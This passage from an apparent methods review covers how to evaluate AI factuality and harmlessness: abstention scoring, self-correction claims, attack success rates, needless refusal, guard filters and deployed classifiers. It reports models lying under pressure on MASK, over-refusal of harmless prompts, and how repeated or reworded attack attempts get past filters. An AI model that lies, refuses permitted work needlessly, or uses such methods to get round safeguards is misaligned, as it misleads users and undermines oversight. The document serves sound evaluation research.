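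Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring, with p = 0, rewards guessing. A wrong answer loses no points, so any chance of being right makes a guess better than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on tests that give no credit has a reason to discourage abstention, and a checker that withholds answers it judges wrong can lower the score but not raise it.

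As a remedy, the paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The break-even penalty of two thirds in the example corresponds to a target of 40%. At a target of 75%, with a penalty of 3, A would score −20 and B +36. But A might also have abstained if its instructions had mentioned the penalty, so both systems need to be told about it.

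For a fuller comparison, the evaluator can plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. This means ranking a system's answers by confidence and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. B has a single point, with 60% of questions answered and an error rate of 10%. A answers every question with an error rate of 30%, but keeping only its more confident answers gives further points at lower shares. If 57 of A's 60 most confident answers are right, its error rate at 60% is 5%, and a simple confidence threshold would beat B's checker. If only 48 are right, its error rate is 20% and the checker is better.

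Evaluators can't draw this curve from the wording of answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). Better measures are the probability the model assigns to its answer and how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times.

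Preference training can damage these signals. Kalai and colleagues reprint a plot from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the problem to raters' preference for confident answers, which the reward model learns. A checker that relies on the model's confidence may therefore work better on the base model than on the preference-trained one, which is another reason to test it on both.

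### Factuality tuning against decoding-time methods

Preference labels can also reward accuracy instead of general appeal. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on such labels and compared the results with those of methods that don't change the weights. The models are now old, but few studies have compared the two approaches on the same base models.

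The tasks were to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For each training prompt, the team sampled several answers and scored them with FactScore. In this method, GPT-3.5 splits a text into single facts, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a small Llama model checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. In every pair of answers, the one with the higher share of supported facts became the preferred answer for DPO. Ten answers for each of 296 people gave up to 13,320 biography pairs without human labeling. The test used 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions.

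The two rival methods work while the model is generating text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with true claims. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's earlier and later layers and favours words that become more probable in the later ones. Both need access to the model's internals, so neither is strictly an external correction layer. The table gives the average share of claims that FactScore judged correct, starting from a model with supervised tuning only.

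| Base and task | Neither | ITI | DoLa | Factuality tuning | Tuning and DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8% | 66.9% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 86.4% |
| Llama 1, medical | 63.0% | 63.3% | 57.6% | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1% | 76.0% | 69.6% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2, medical | 63.5% | 73.0% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.4% |

Factuality tuning alone beat both ITI and DoLa in every row. If ITI is left out, the table also crosses factuality tuning with DoLa, and DoLa's effect varied widely. By itself, DoLa helped in two rows and hurt in two. Added to the tuned model, it helped in three and hurt in one. Judged only on Llama 2 biographies, DoLa would have seemed useless.

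Ordinary preference training improved factual accuracy much less, so the training's target mattered more than its use of preferences. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with human preferences, got 74.8% of claims right in biographies and 63.6% in medical answers.

Precision again does not reflect how much each system wrote. On Llama 2 biographies, ITI averaged 18.50 correct and 5.75 incorrect claims, and the tuned model averaged 17.06 and 2.00. ITI would still be the better choice for anyone who considers an incorrect claim less than about 0.38 times as bad as a correct claim is good.

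The comparison also favours tuning in some respects. Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to label the training data and to score the results. ITI used FactScore labels too, but DoLa had no training data, so its weaker results may partly reflect less information. Tian and colleagues also had human raters check the tuned Llama 1. The raters found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, close to the gain FactScore measured. On medical answers, they found a rise of 17.6 points, compared with 27.2 on FactScore, so FactScore exaggerated the gain. The raters did not assess ITI or DoLa.

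Later papers improved on Tian and colleagues' method of tuning for factuality alone. *FLAME* (2024) reports that this method makes models worse at following instructions, while tuning for instruction-following alone encourages long, detailed answers that contain more false claims. Training for both goals together improved both. Plain DPO learns from whole answers, so it also reinforces false sentences in the preferred answer and discourages true ones in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves those sentences out of the training signal. In its tests, 77.5% of claims were correct, compared with 68.4% for plain DPO, and the number of correct claims also rose.

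These comparisons make a good case for training on factual accuracy, but none of them includes a corrector or a retrieval-based checker, so they don't show whether such training works better than external correction.

### Why many self-correction gains disappeared

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information. Early papers reported large gains, many of which came from unfair comparisons.

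Some studies used the correct answers to stop the model's self-correction as soon as it was right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated one such procedure with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When they removed the correct answers and left the stopping decision to the model, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds.

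The original gain required little skill. Each question has five options. A program that learns its answer is wrong can guess among the other four, and if it is wrong again, among the remaining three. Guessing this way would correct half of its errors on average, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of the way to the reported result.

Other studies compared methods that generated different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that a debate using nine responses solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but taking the most common of nine independent answers did better, at 88.2%. The debate's gain over a single answer came from the extra responses.

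A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. One paper reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that requires a text to include certain words, but its feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

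*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider literature and found no convincing case of models correcting their own answers on general tasks when their only feedback came from prompting themselves. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as naming several politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and with fine-tuning on large amounts of feedback data. *CRITIC* (2023) had similarly found that correction improved answers when models used outside tools but could make them worse without those tools.

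More recent results are mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports average gains for the Self-Refine method on six tests, including a rise from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But the 18.6% baseline is below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among GPQA's four options, which suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

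*The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes one reason a model's score can rise without its answers improving. The scoring program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and it may fail if the model runs out of space or uses the wrong format. A second attempt that only repairs the format then looks like a corrected error. The paper separates changes in the content of answers from changes in whether the program can read them, and any test of a rewriter could do the same.

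Studies should also count the correct answers that revision makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revision improved Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points on school mathematics but turned 19.1% of its initially correct answers into wrong ones. These figures imply that at most about 63% of the model's first attempts were correct, so much of the gain could have come from fixing badly formatted answers. Zhang also compared always accepting the revision, never accepting it and deciding case by case, and found that no policy was best in all settings.

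A model can have a high correction rate even when correction achieves little. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make deeper errors. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors in 500 problems and corrected about five, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

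### Current instruments

SimpleQA Verified, from Google, tests factual recall with 1,000 short questions, a cleaned-up selection from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Each question has one undisputed answer, and the grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and precision over those attempted. It works out as

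F1 = 2C / (N + T)

where C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and T the number attempted. System A would score 0.70 and System B 0.675. F1 punishes errors more than plain accuracy does, but it still rewards some guessing. One more attempt raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, so A should guess at anything above 35%. A study of abstaining systems should therefore publish all three counts.

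Google's FACTS benchmarks cover several kinds of factuality. FACTS Grounding gives the model a request and a long document, and language-model judges decide whether the answer addresses the request and is supported by the document. The first condition prevents a system from scoring well with answers that are faithful to the document but useless. Other parts of FACTS test recall from the model's weights and the use of search. A checker could improve grounding and search without improving recall, so an overall average would hide which abilities it improves.

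MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures honesty. It first uses neutral questions to find out what a model takes to be true, then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesman. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier statement, whether or not that statement was correct. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A rewriter may replace a model's lie with a truthful answer, so evaluators should run MASK on the model both with and without the rewriter.

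For long answers, claim-by-claim checking in the style of FactScore remains the basic method. Its main weakness is that a system can raise precision by saying less. Tian and colleagues' alternative version used the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia to choose the preferred answers. It raised Llama 1's share of correct claims in biographies from 56.8% to 78.3% but lowered the number of correct claims per biography from 13.78 to 10.59, so reports should give both figures. The method also weights every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong middle name.

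### Giving both arms the same sources

A retrieval-based checker usually has a search engine, while the preference-trained model it is compared with often answers from memory, so the checker may score higher because of the search engine. In an invented example, a preference-trained model answers 55% of questions correctly from memory, and a base model without preference training reaches 75% with a search-based checker. If the preference-trained model reaches 78% when it can read the same pages, the 20-point gap came from access to information.

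Kamoi and colleagues call it unfair to claim that correction improves a model's best answers if only the corrector can search. Their example is RARR, which looks up evidence for a finished draft. A study can still legitimately test whether RARR's final answers are better than those of other systems, as long as it makes clear that the others had no search.

The easiest way to equalise access to evidence is to retrieve a fixed set of passages for each question and give them to every system. This isolates how well each system uses evidence, but it removes one advantage of a checker, which can search for the specific claims in a draft and may find pages that a search on the original question would miss. A second test should therefore let each system write its own queries, with the same search engine, saved copy of the pages and limit on searches. The preference-trained model should also be allowed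 to draft, search and revise.

Researchers should exclude from search any pages that reproduce the benchmark's questions and answers, since a system may otherwise find the answer key. They should also score answers against sources the checker does not use, so that an error repeated from Wikipedia, for example, is not marked correct.

Some errors will remain even if both systems have the same access to search. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials instead of 1. A search engine would help little here, though a related model that reasons step by step got it right. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing, so the test needs a penalty for errors whether or not the systems can search.

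## Measurement studies: harmlessness and needless refusal

Evaluators can check truthfulness against a list of correct answers, but they have no such list for harmlessness, because several very different replies to a dangerous request are acceptable, from a flat refusal to a useful warning. Results therefore depend heavily on what the evaluators choose to score.

### The request, the refusal, the content and the help

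The table shows how three common kinds of scoring treat four possible replies to the householder who asks about clearing wasps with bleach and ammonia. The helpfulness scale comes from the OpenAI study *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A score of 1 means no value to the user, 2 means safety information but no direct help, 3 means partial help or a suitable alternative, and 4 means a full answer. The team leaves unsafe replies out of its helpfulness averages.

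| Reply | Refusal? | Harmful content? | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Yes | No | 1 |
| A warning about the toxic gas | No | No | 2 |
| The warning and a safe way to remove wasps | No | No | 3 |
| Proportions for the mixture | No | Yes | Left out |

If a test counts only refusals as safe, the two warnings fail, as does the reply that gives the proportions. *AIR-BENCH Live* would probably give the warnings half marks, as partial answers. A test that judges content treats the first three replies as equally safe, and only a helpfulness score separates them. An evaluator can also score the request alone, which is enough to test an input filter but gives all four replies the same result. A filter with a stock refusal therefore does best on a test of refusals, while a corrector or a model that redirects users does best on a test of helpfulness.

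Refusals can be hard to detect. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched answers for 22 phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry". In one of their tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only 7.1% of a system's answers contained such a phrase, while a judge model classified 99.6% as free of the harmful behaviour. The system had declined politely, using different wording. A raw Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher with the judge (52.5%) than with the phrase search (17.5%), but this was because it often wrote incoherent text, which is harmless but not a refusal.

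*CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on requests for help with computer security and checks whether the help worked. Its utility score is the share of permitted requests that the model completed successfully, and its threat score is the same share for risky requests. Agreeing to a risky request and then failing at it therefore does not raise a model's threat score.

### When attack success rates are comparable

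In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves its goal against a given system. To define that probability, a study has to specify what counts as success, the population of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts.

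Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, it must make sense to compare the probabilities behind them, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Second, the rates must measure those probabilities accurately, which is measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

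Unequal numbers of attempts cause the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first rate came from 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%. The extra attempts alone could therefore account for the whole gap.

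To test the effect of repetition alone, the team sent 160 published requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The study that published the requests reported 31% for single answers from this model, 88% for its most effective attack and less than 60% for most of its other attacks, with about 50 attempts for each attack. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% is not strictly comparable with those figures, but it is still strong evidence that a study of repeated attacks needs plain repetition as its baseline.

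Another experiment, on 100 requests, varied how randomly the model chose its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before.

The number of attempts matters when comparing a filter with a trained model. Suppose that both let through 2% of harmful requests on a single attempt, and that the model behind the filter always complies. The trained model's answers vary at random, so it has a 2% chance of complying with each request on each attempt. The input filter classifies a given request the same way every time, so the same 2% of requests always get through. After 50 identical attempts, the trained model has complied at least once with 64% of the requests, while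 the filtered system has complied with only 2%. An attacker who rewords the request would do better against the filter than this suggests. A study should therefore report results for one attempt and for a stated larger number, and allow the same freedom to reword against both systems.

### Requests and judges that distort the rate

The same paper found that many of the 160 "harmful" requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that answering ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. Refusing such requests lowers a system's attack success rate, so a filter that blocks too much can appear better than it is.

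The measured rates are also distorted when the judge's error rates differ between the systems, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both. In the paper's worked example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. A study should therefore report, for each system, how often the judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones.

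Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Judges probably misclassify the outputs of a filter and a trained model at different rates, because a filter's stock refusal is easy to classify and a trained model's partial answer is hard. Separately, some judges are biased towards apologies.

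For this comparison, meeting the paper's two conditions means using the same goals, number of attempts, scorer and definition of success for both systems. The goals should not come from a search for requests that defeat only one of the systems. An attempt should mean one message from the user, however many drafts the system writes internally. Scoring should cover only the output the user would see, so a harmful draft that a filter blocks counts as a failed attack. Researchers should decide before testing whether a safe partial answer counts as success.

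### Ten thousand requests

Attack success rates also don't measure how often harmless requests are blocked or refused. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. A filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. A preference-trained model refuses 85% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Filter | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through, of 100 | 5 | 15 |
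| Harmless requests refused, of 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| Share of all refusals that were justified | 16% | 46% |

The filter's attack success rate is a third as high, but it turns away five times as many innocent users. It prevents ten more harmful answers and adds 396 needless refusals, so it is the better choice only if a harmful answer does more than about 40 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That is clearly true of instructions that could kill people, but doubtful for crude jokes.

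Single-number summaries implicitly set how much a harmful answer counts relative to a needless refusal. *CyberDualEval* defines refusal quality as the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal, minus one. The filter scores 0.90 and the trained model 0.84. The measure gives both rates equal weight, and this service has 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, so one harmful answer lowers the score as much as 99 needless refusals.

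F1, the usual score for guard models, has a different weakness in that it depends on the share of harmful requests in the test. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this filter's F1 would be 0.95. On the 10,000 requests it is 0.28, since most of what the filter blocks is harmless. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text for Shieldstral, a recent guard with 3 billion parameters, against 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69.1% for LlamaGuard-4-12B. Such scores rank guards on a given mix of prompts, but a developer can't tell from them how many users each guard would turn away.

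### Moving the threshold

The comparison is easier to interpret if both systems refuse the same share of harmless requests. Many filters make this possible because they score the text and block whatever exceeds an adjustable threshold. Shieldstral, for instance, answers a yes-or-no question about the text, and the system converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score from zero to one.

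In the example, the developer would raise the threshold until the filter blocks 1% of harmless requests, as the trained model does. The filter would then also block fewer harmful requests. How many fewer depends on the filter and must be measured. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests followed two bell curves of equal width, the filter would now block about 83% of harmful requests, compared with the trained model's 85%. In that case, the filter's large lead in safety at the original threshold would have come entirely from refusing more readily.

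Matching systems at a refusal rate as low as 1% requires many harmless prompts, because a system that refuses 10 of 1,000 could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A trained model often has only one operating point, because its refusals are part of the text it writes and there is no score to adjust. To get another, researchers usually have to retrain it with a different balance of rewards. The training method also affects the operating point. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B refused the harmless questions in TruthfulQA. Two versions trained with RLHF refused 18.9% and 21.2%, and two trained with variants of DPO refused 6.5% and 6.7%. GPT-4o rated the RLHF versions as more harmless, at 8.6 and 8.4 against 5.9 and 6.5. The same filter could therefore do better than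 one of these models and worse than another.

Liang and colleagues also describe a way to get more than a single point from a preference-trained model. They train one model on a set of preferences and another on the same preferences reversed, then subtract the second model's weights from the first's. Adding more or less of this difference to a base model changes how cautious it is without further training. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly when each was varied across five levels. However, the team scored these changes with reward models instead of counting refusals, so the result is not yet the curve needed for a comparison with a filter.

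### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Ordinary harmless requests rarely trigger a refusal, so researchers build test sets from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts, 450 in total, so that a system cannot do well by answering everything. Researchers have to count refusals of the safe prompts separately to measure needless refusal, because the overall refusal rate includes refusals of unsafe prompts.

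According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), OR-Bench consists of safe prompts that a cautious model is likely to refuse, and OR-Bench-Hard is its difficult subset. PHTest uses harmless requests containing sensitive words. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble its harmful ones.

Refusal rates on these sets are much higher than in normal use. Suppose a system refuses a third of such look-alikes and one in a thousand other harmless requests. If look-alikes make up 2% of harmless traffic, the system refuses about 0.8% of harmless requests overall. The test sets are good for comparing systems, but their refusal rates should not go into a calculation like the one for 10,000 requests.

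*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines XSTest with four other benchmarks and reports results for 24 models on all five. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. The other three are SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 unsafe prompts, HarmBench, with 321, and a collection of 38,961 attacks published by Anthropic. A language model scores the answers to these three for harmfulness, so a program that refused everything should get top marks on all three. Only XSTest tests directly for needless refusal. HELM Safety is useful for checking that different developers' models faced the same questions, but an evaluator who wants to know how a model balances harmlessness against needless refusal has to look at its XSTest results separately.

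### The Llama Guard baselines in ALIGNBEAM

Chawla and colleagues tested filters as baselines for their own method, ALIGNBEAM, which mixes the word predictions of a small safety-trained model into the opening of another model's answer. For these baselines, they attached the guard model Llama Guard to a raw Llama 3.1 8B to check either prompts or responses. The table gives accuracy on two test sets, as scored by judge models, followed by the share of answers to OR-Bench-Hard that contained a refusal phrase.

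| System | Accuracy, HarmBench | Accuracy, OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal phrases, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 49.1% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| With prompt filter | 98.8% | 2.6% | 34.5% |
| With response filter | 99.4% | 0.1% | 34.6% |
| With ALIGNBEAM | 91.6% | 6.2% | 22.3% |

Across four sets of harmful prompts, the filters' accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 100%. On the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, their accuracy was 2.6% or less, but the model scored only 13.6% even without a filter. The filters' low accuracy therefore may not mean that they blocked nearly every harmless prompt, which is how Chawla and colleagues describe it.

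The paper defines accuracy on harmless sets as the share of answers that the judge, Llama Guard 3, classifies as safe or compliant. The response filter's reported accuracy of 0.1% doesn't fit that definition. The filter passes only answers that Llama Guard classifies as safe, and about two thirds of its final answers contained no refusal phrase. Those answers should have counted as both safe and compliant, which would put accuracy near 65%. They weren't blocked answers whose wording the phrase search missed, since the search found refusals in 98.2% of the same filter's answers to HarmBench.

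The column makes sense if it shows the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard would then have flagged 13.6% of the raw model's answers and, as expected, almost none of the answers it had already filtered. This reading is an inference, because the paper does not state it. The refusal phrases are the better guide to what the filters blocked, and they suggest that the filters turned away at most about a third of these prompts. Some of the matches are probably spurious, because the list of phrases includes words such as "illegal" and 11.0% of the unfiltered answers also matched.

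Chawla and colleagues conclude that ALIGNBEAM balances harmlessness and needless refusal substantially better than the filters do. It refused fewer of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, 22.3% against about 34.5%. By the same phrase search, it also refused fewer of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, 79.6% against 98.2%. The systems were compared at different operating points, and the team did not adjust Llama Guard's threshold. To support their conclusion, they would need to raise that threshold until Llama Guard also refused 22.3% of OR-Bench-Hard, then compare the two systems on HarmBench.

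### FORTRESS and its paired prompts

Most studies take their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, which may differ in subject and style. A filter can then score well by recognising the subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. The prompts cover weapons capable of mass harm, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* divides these three areas into ten subcategories.

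Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public ranking based on this benchmark, explains that each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. The harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one for a historical account of it. A filter that blocks the whole topic will wrongly block the harmless prompt along with the harmful one.

Each harmful prompt also has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular pieces of dangerous information. Three language models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The response's risk score is the percentage of questions answered yes. For the harmless partners, GPT-4o mini checks only whether the system refused. The table shows some of the results. Lower is better in both columns.

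| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

The most informative comparisons are between models with nearly the same risk score. Among such pairs, Claude Opus 4 with thinking refused less than half as many harmless prompts as Claude Sonnet 4, and o3-mini refused less than half as many as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the table, but we can't tell from these figures whether it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than o3 or refuses more of both.

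Newer models do not always have lower risk scores. The best score on Scale AI's chart, which covers more models than its table, is 8.24. Muse Spark scores 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking scores 20.52, each with a margin of error of about three points. Both scores are higher than those of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. The chart gives only risk scores, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts these models refused. Inspect Evals runs the harmless prompts as a separate task, so it is easy to test only the harmful ones.

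The ranking compares whole models from different developers, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of filtering. But the prompts would suit a crossed design. With paired prompts, researchers could also count the pairs in which a system handles both requests correctly. A filter that blocks every sensitive topic and a model that answers everything would both score zero.

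### Severity

The risk score in FORTRESS gives each question about an answer equal weight. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to a Korean setting, weights the questions by the severity of the harm they concern. Suppose a prompt has five questions, one about a critical detail, with a weight of 3, and four about minor details, with a weight of 1 each. An answer that reveals only the critical detail scores 20% without weights and 43% with them, while an answer that reveals two minor details scores 40% and 29%. The choice of weights can therefore reverse a ranking, so researchers should fix the weights before they see any answers.

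Yuan and colleagues instead grade severity for the whole answer. A model rates each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

These figures are shares of unsafe answers, not of all answers, so they can mislead when a trained model is compared with a filtered one. Suppose a trained model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts, and 30% of those answers are seriously unsafe, while a filtered model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, and 60% of those are seriously unsafe. The filtered model's failures look worse on average, but it gives seriously unsafe answers to 1.2% of prompts, compared with 3% for the trained model. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts,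 so its serious failures fell as a share of both unsafe answers and all answers.

### Training for safe partial answers

That study is mainly about a change in what preference training rewards. Earlier OpenAI models learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In one example, o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded technical, but refused when a slightly different wording of the same request sounded malicious.

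Safe-completion training rewards the answer instead. One reward model gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the final reward is

r = h · s

A seriously unsafe answer gets no credit, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. A refusal that offers constructive alternatives can score well, as can a general answer that leaves out dangerous details.

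Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each approach, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts stayed about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on the four-point scale for malicious ones.

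That last gain is less impressive than it sounds. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so a model could gain a point on malicious requests just by adding that information. The averages also cover only each model's safe answers, which may come from different prompts for different models.

The human evaluation is better evidence. Three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model was which. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. The study comes from the company that sells the models, but it keeps the rest of the training the same, which few comparisons do.

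These results mean that a comparison with external correction depends on which preference-trained model is used. A filter that matches a refusal-trained model may do worse than a model that has learned to give safe partial answers, because a block always ends the conversation with a score of 1. A fairer test would let the filter return a message with relevant alternatives, or would replace the filter with a corrector.

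*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) sorts replies to dual-use prompts into refusals, high-level answers, answers that first turn the request into a safer task, and direct answers. Direct answers were often unsafe, but high-level answers can also contain information useful to an attacker, so scorers should check their content before counting them as safe.

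## Tests of deployed systems

Researchers who test a commercial chatbot rarely have its weights, so they measure the whole system and often can't tell which part produced an answer. But tests of deployed systems can provide evidence that laboratory comparisons lack, such as refusal counts from real traffic, actual running costs, and the results of long attacks by people paid to succeed.

### What a commercial interface hides

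Testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, encounter safeguards as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own report on the model's tests and safeguards, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and for work on building frontier AI systems.

When a classifier fires, the result depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The programming interface (API) blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but customers can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Two teams could therefore send Fable 5 the same request, with one scoring a refusal and the other scoring an answer from Opus 4.8.

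The layers can also change while the model's name stays the same. Within two days of the release, Anthropic replaced the safeguard against frontier AI development with one that falls back to an Opus model. A comment in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quotes the card's first version, which said the original safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness and "not be visible to the user". The quotation is second-hand, but the current card's changelog confirms that the safeguard changed. Anyone who tested Fable 5's ability to build training software in those two days may have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's full ability.

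A report on a test of a deployed system should give the product, the date and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and count every block and fallback.

### One trained model with and without classifiers

Developers can remove the safeguards from their own systems, so they can run comparisons that outsiders can't. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such comparison by Anthropic. The classifiers are guard models trained mainly on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway.

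The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had harmlessness training, with and without classifiers that detect chemical weapons content. The test set had 5,681 requests, disguised using techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data.

| Measure | Model alone | Model with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts blocked | 14% | over 95% |
| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | baseline | +0.38 points |
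| Computation | baseline | +23.7% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the difference between them is the effect of adding the classifiers to a trained model. This is one of the comparisons in the crossed design.

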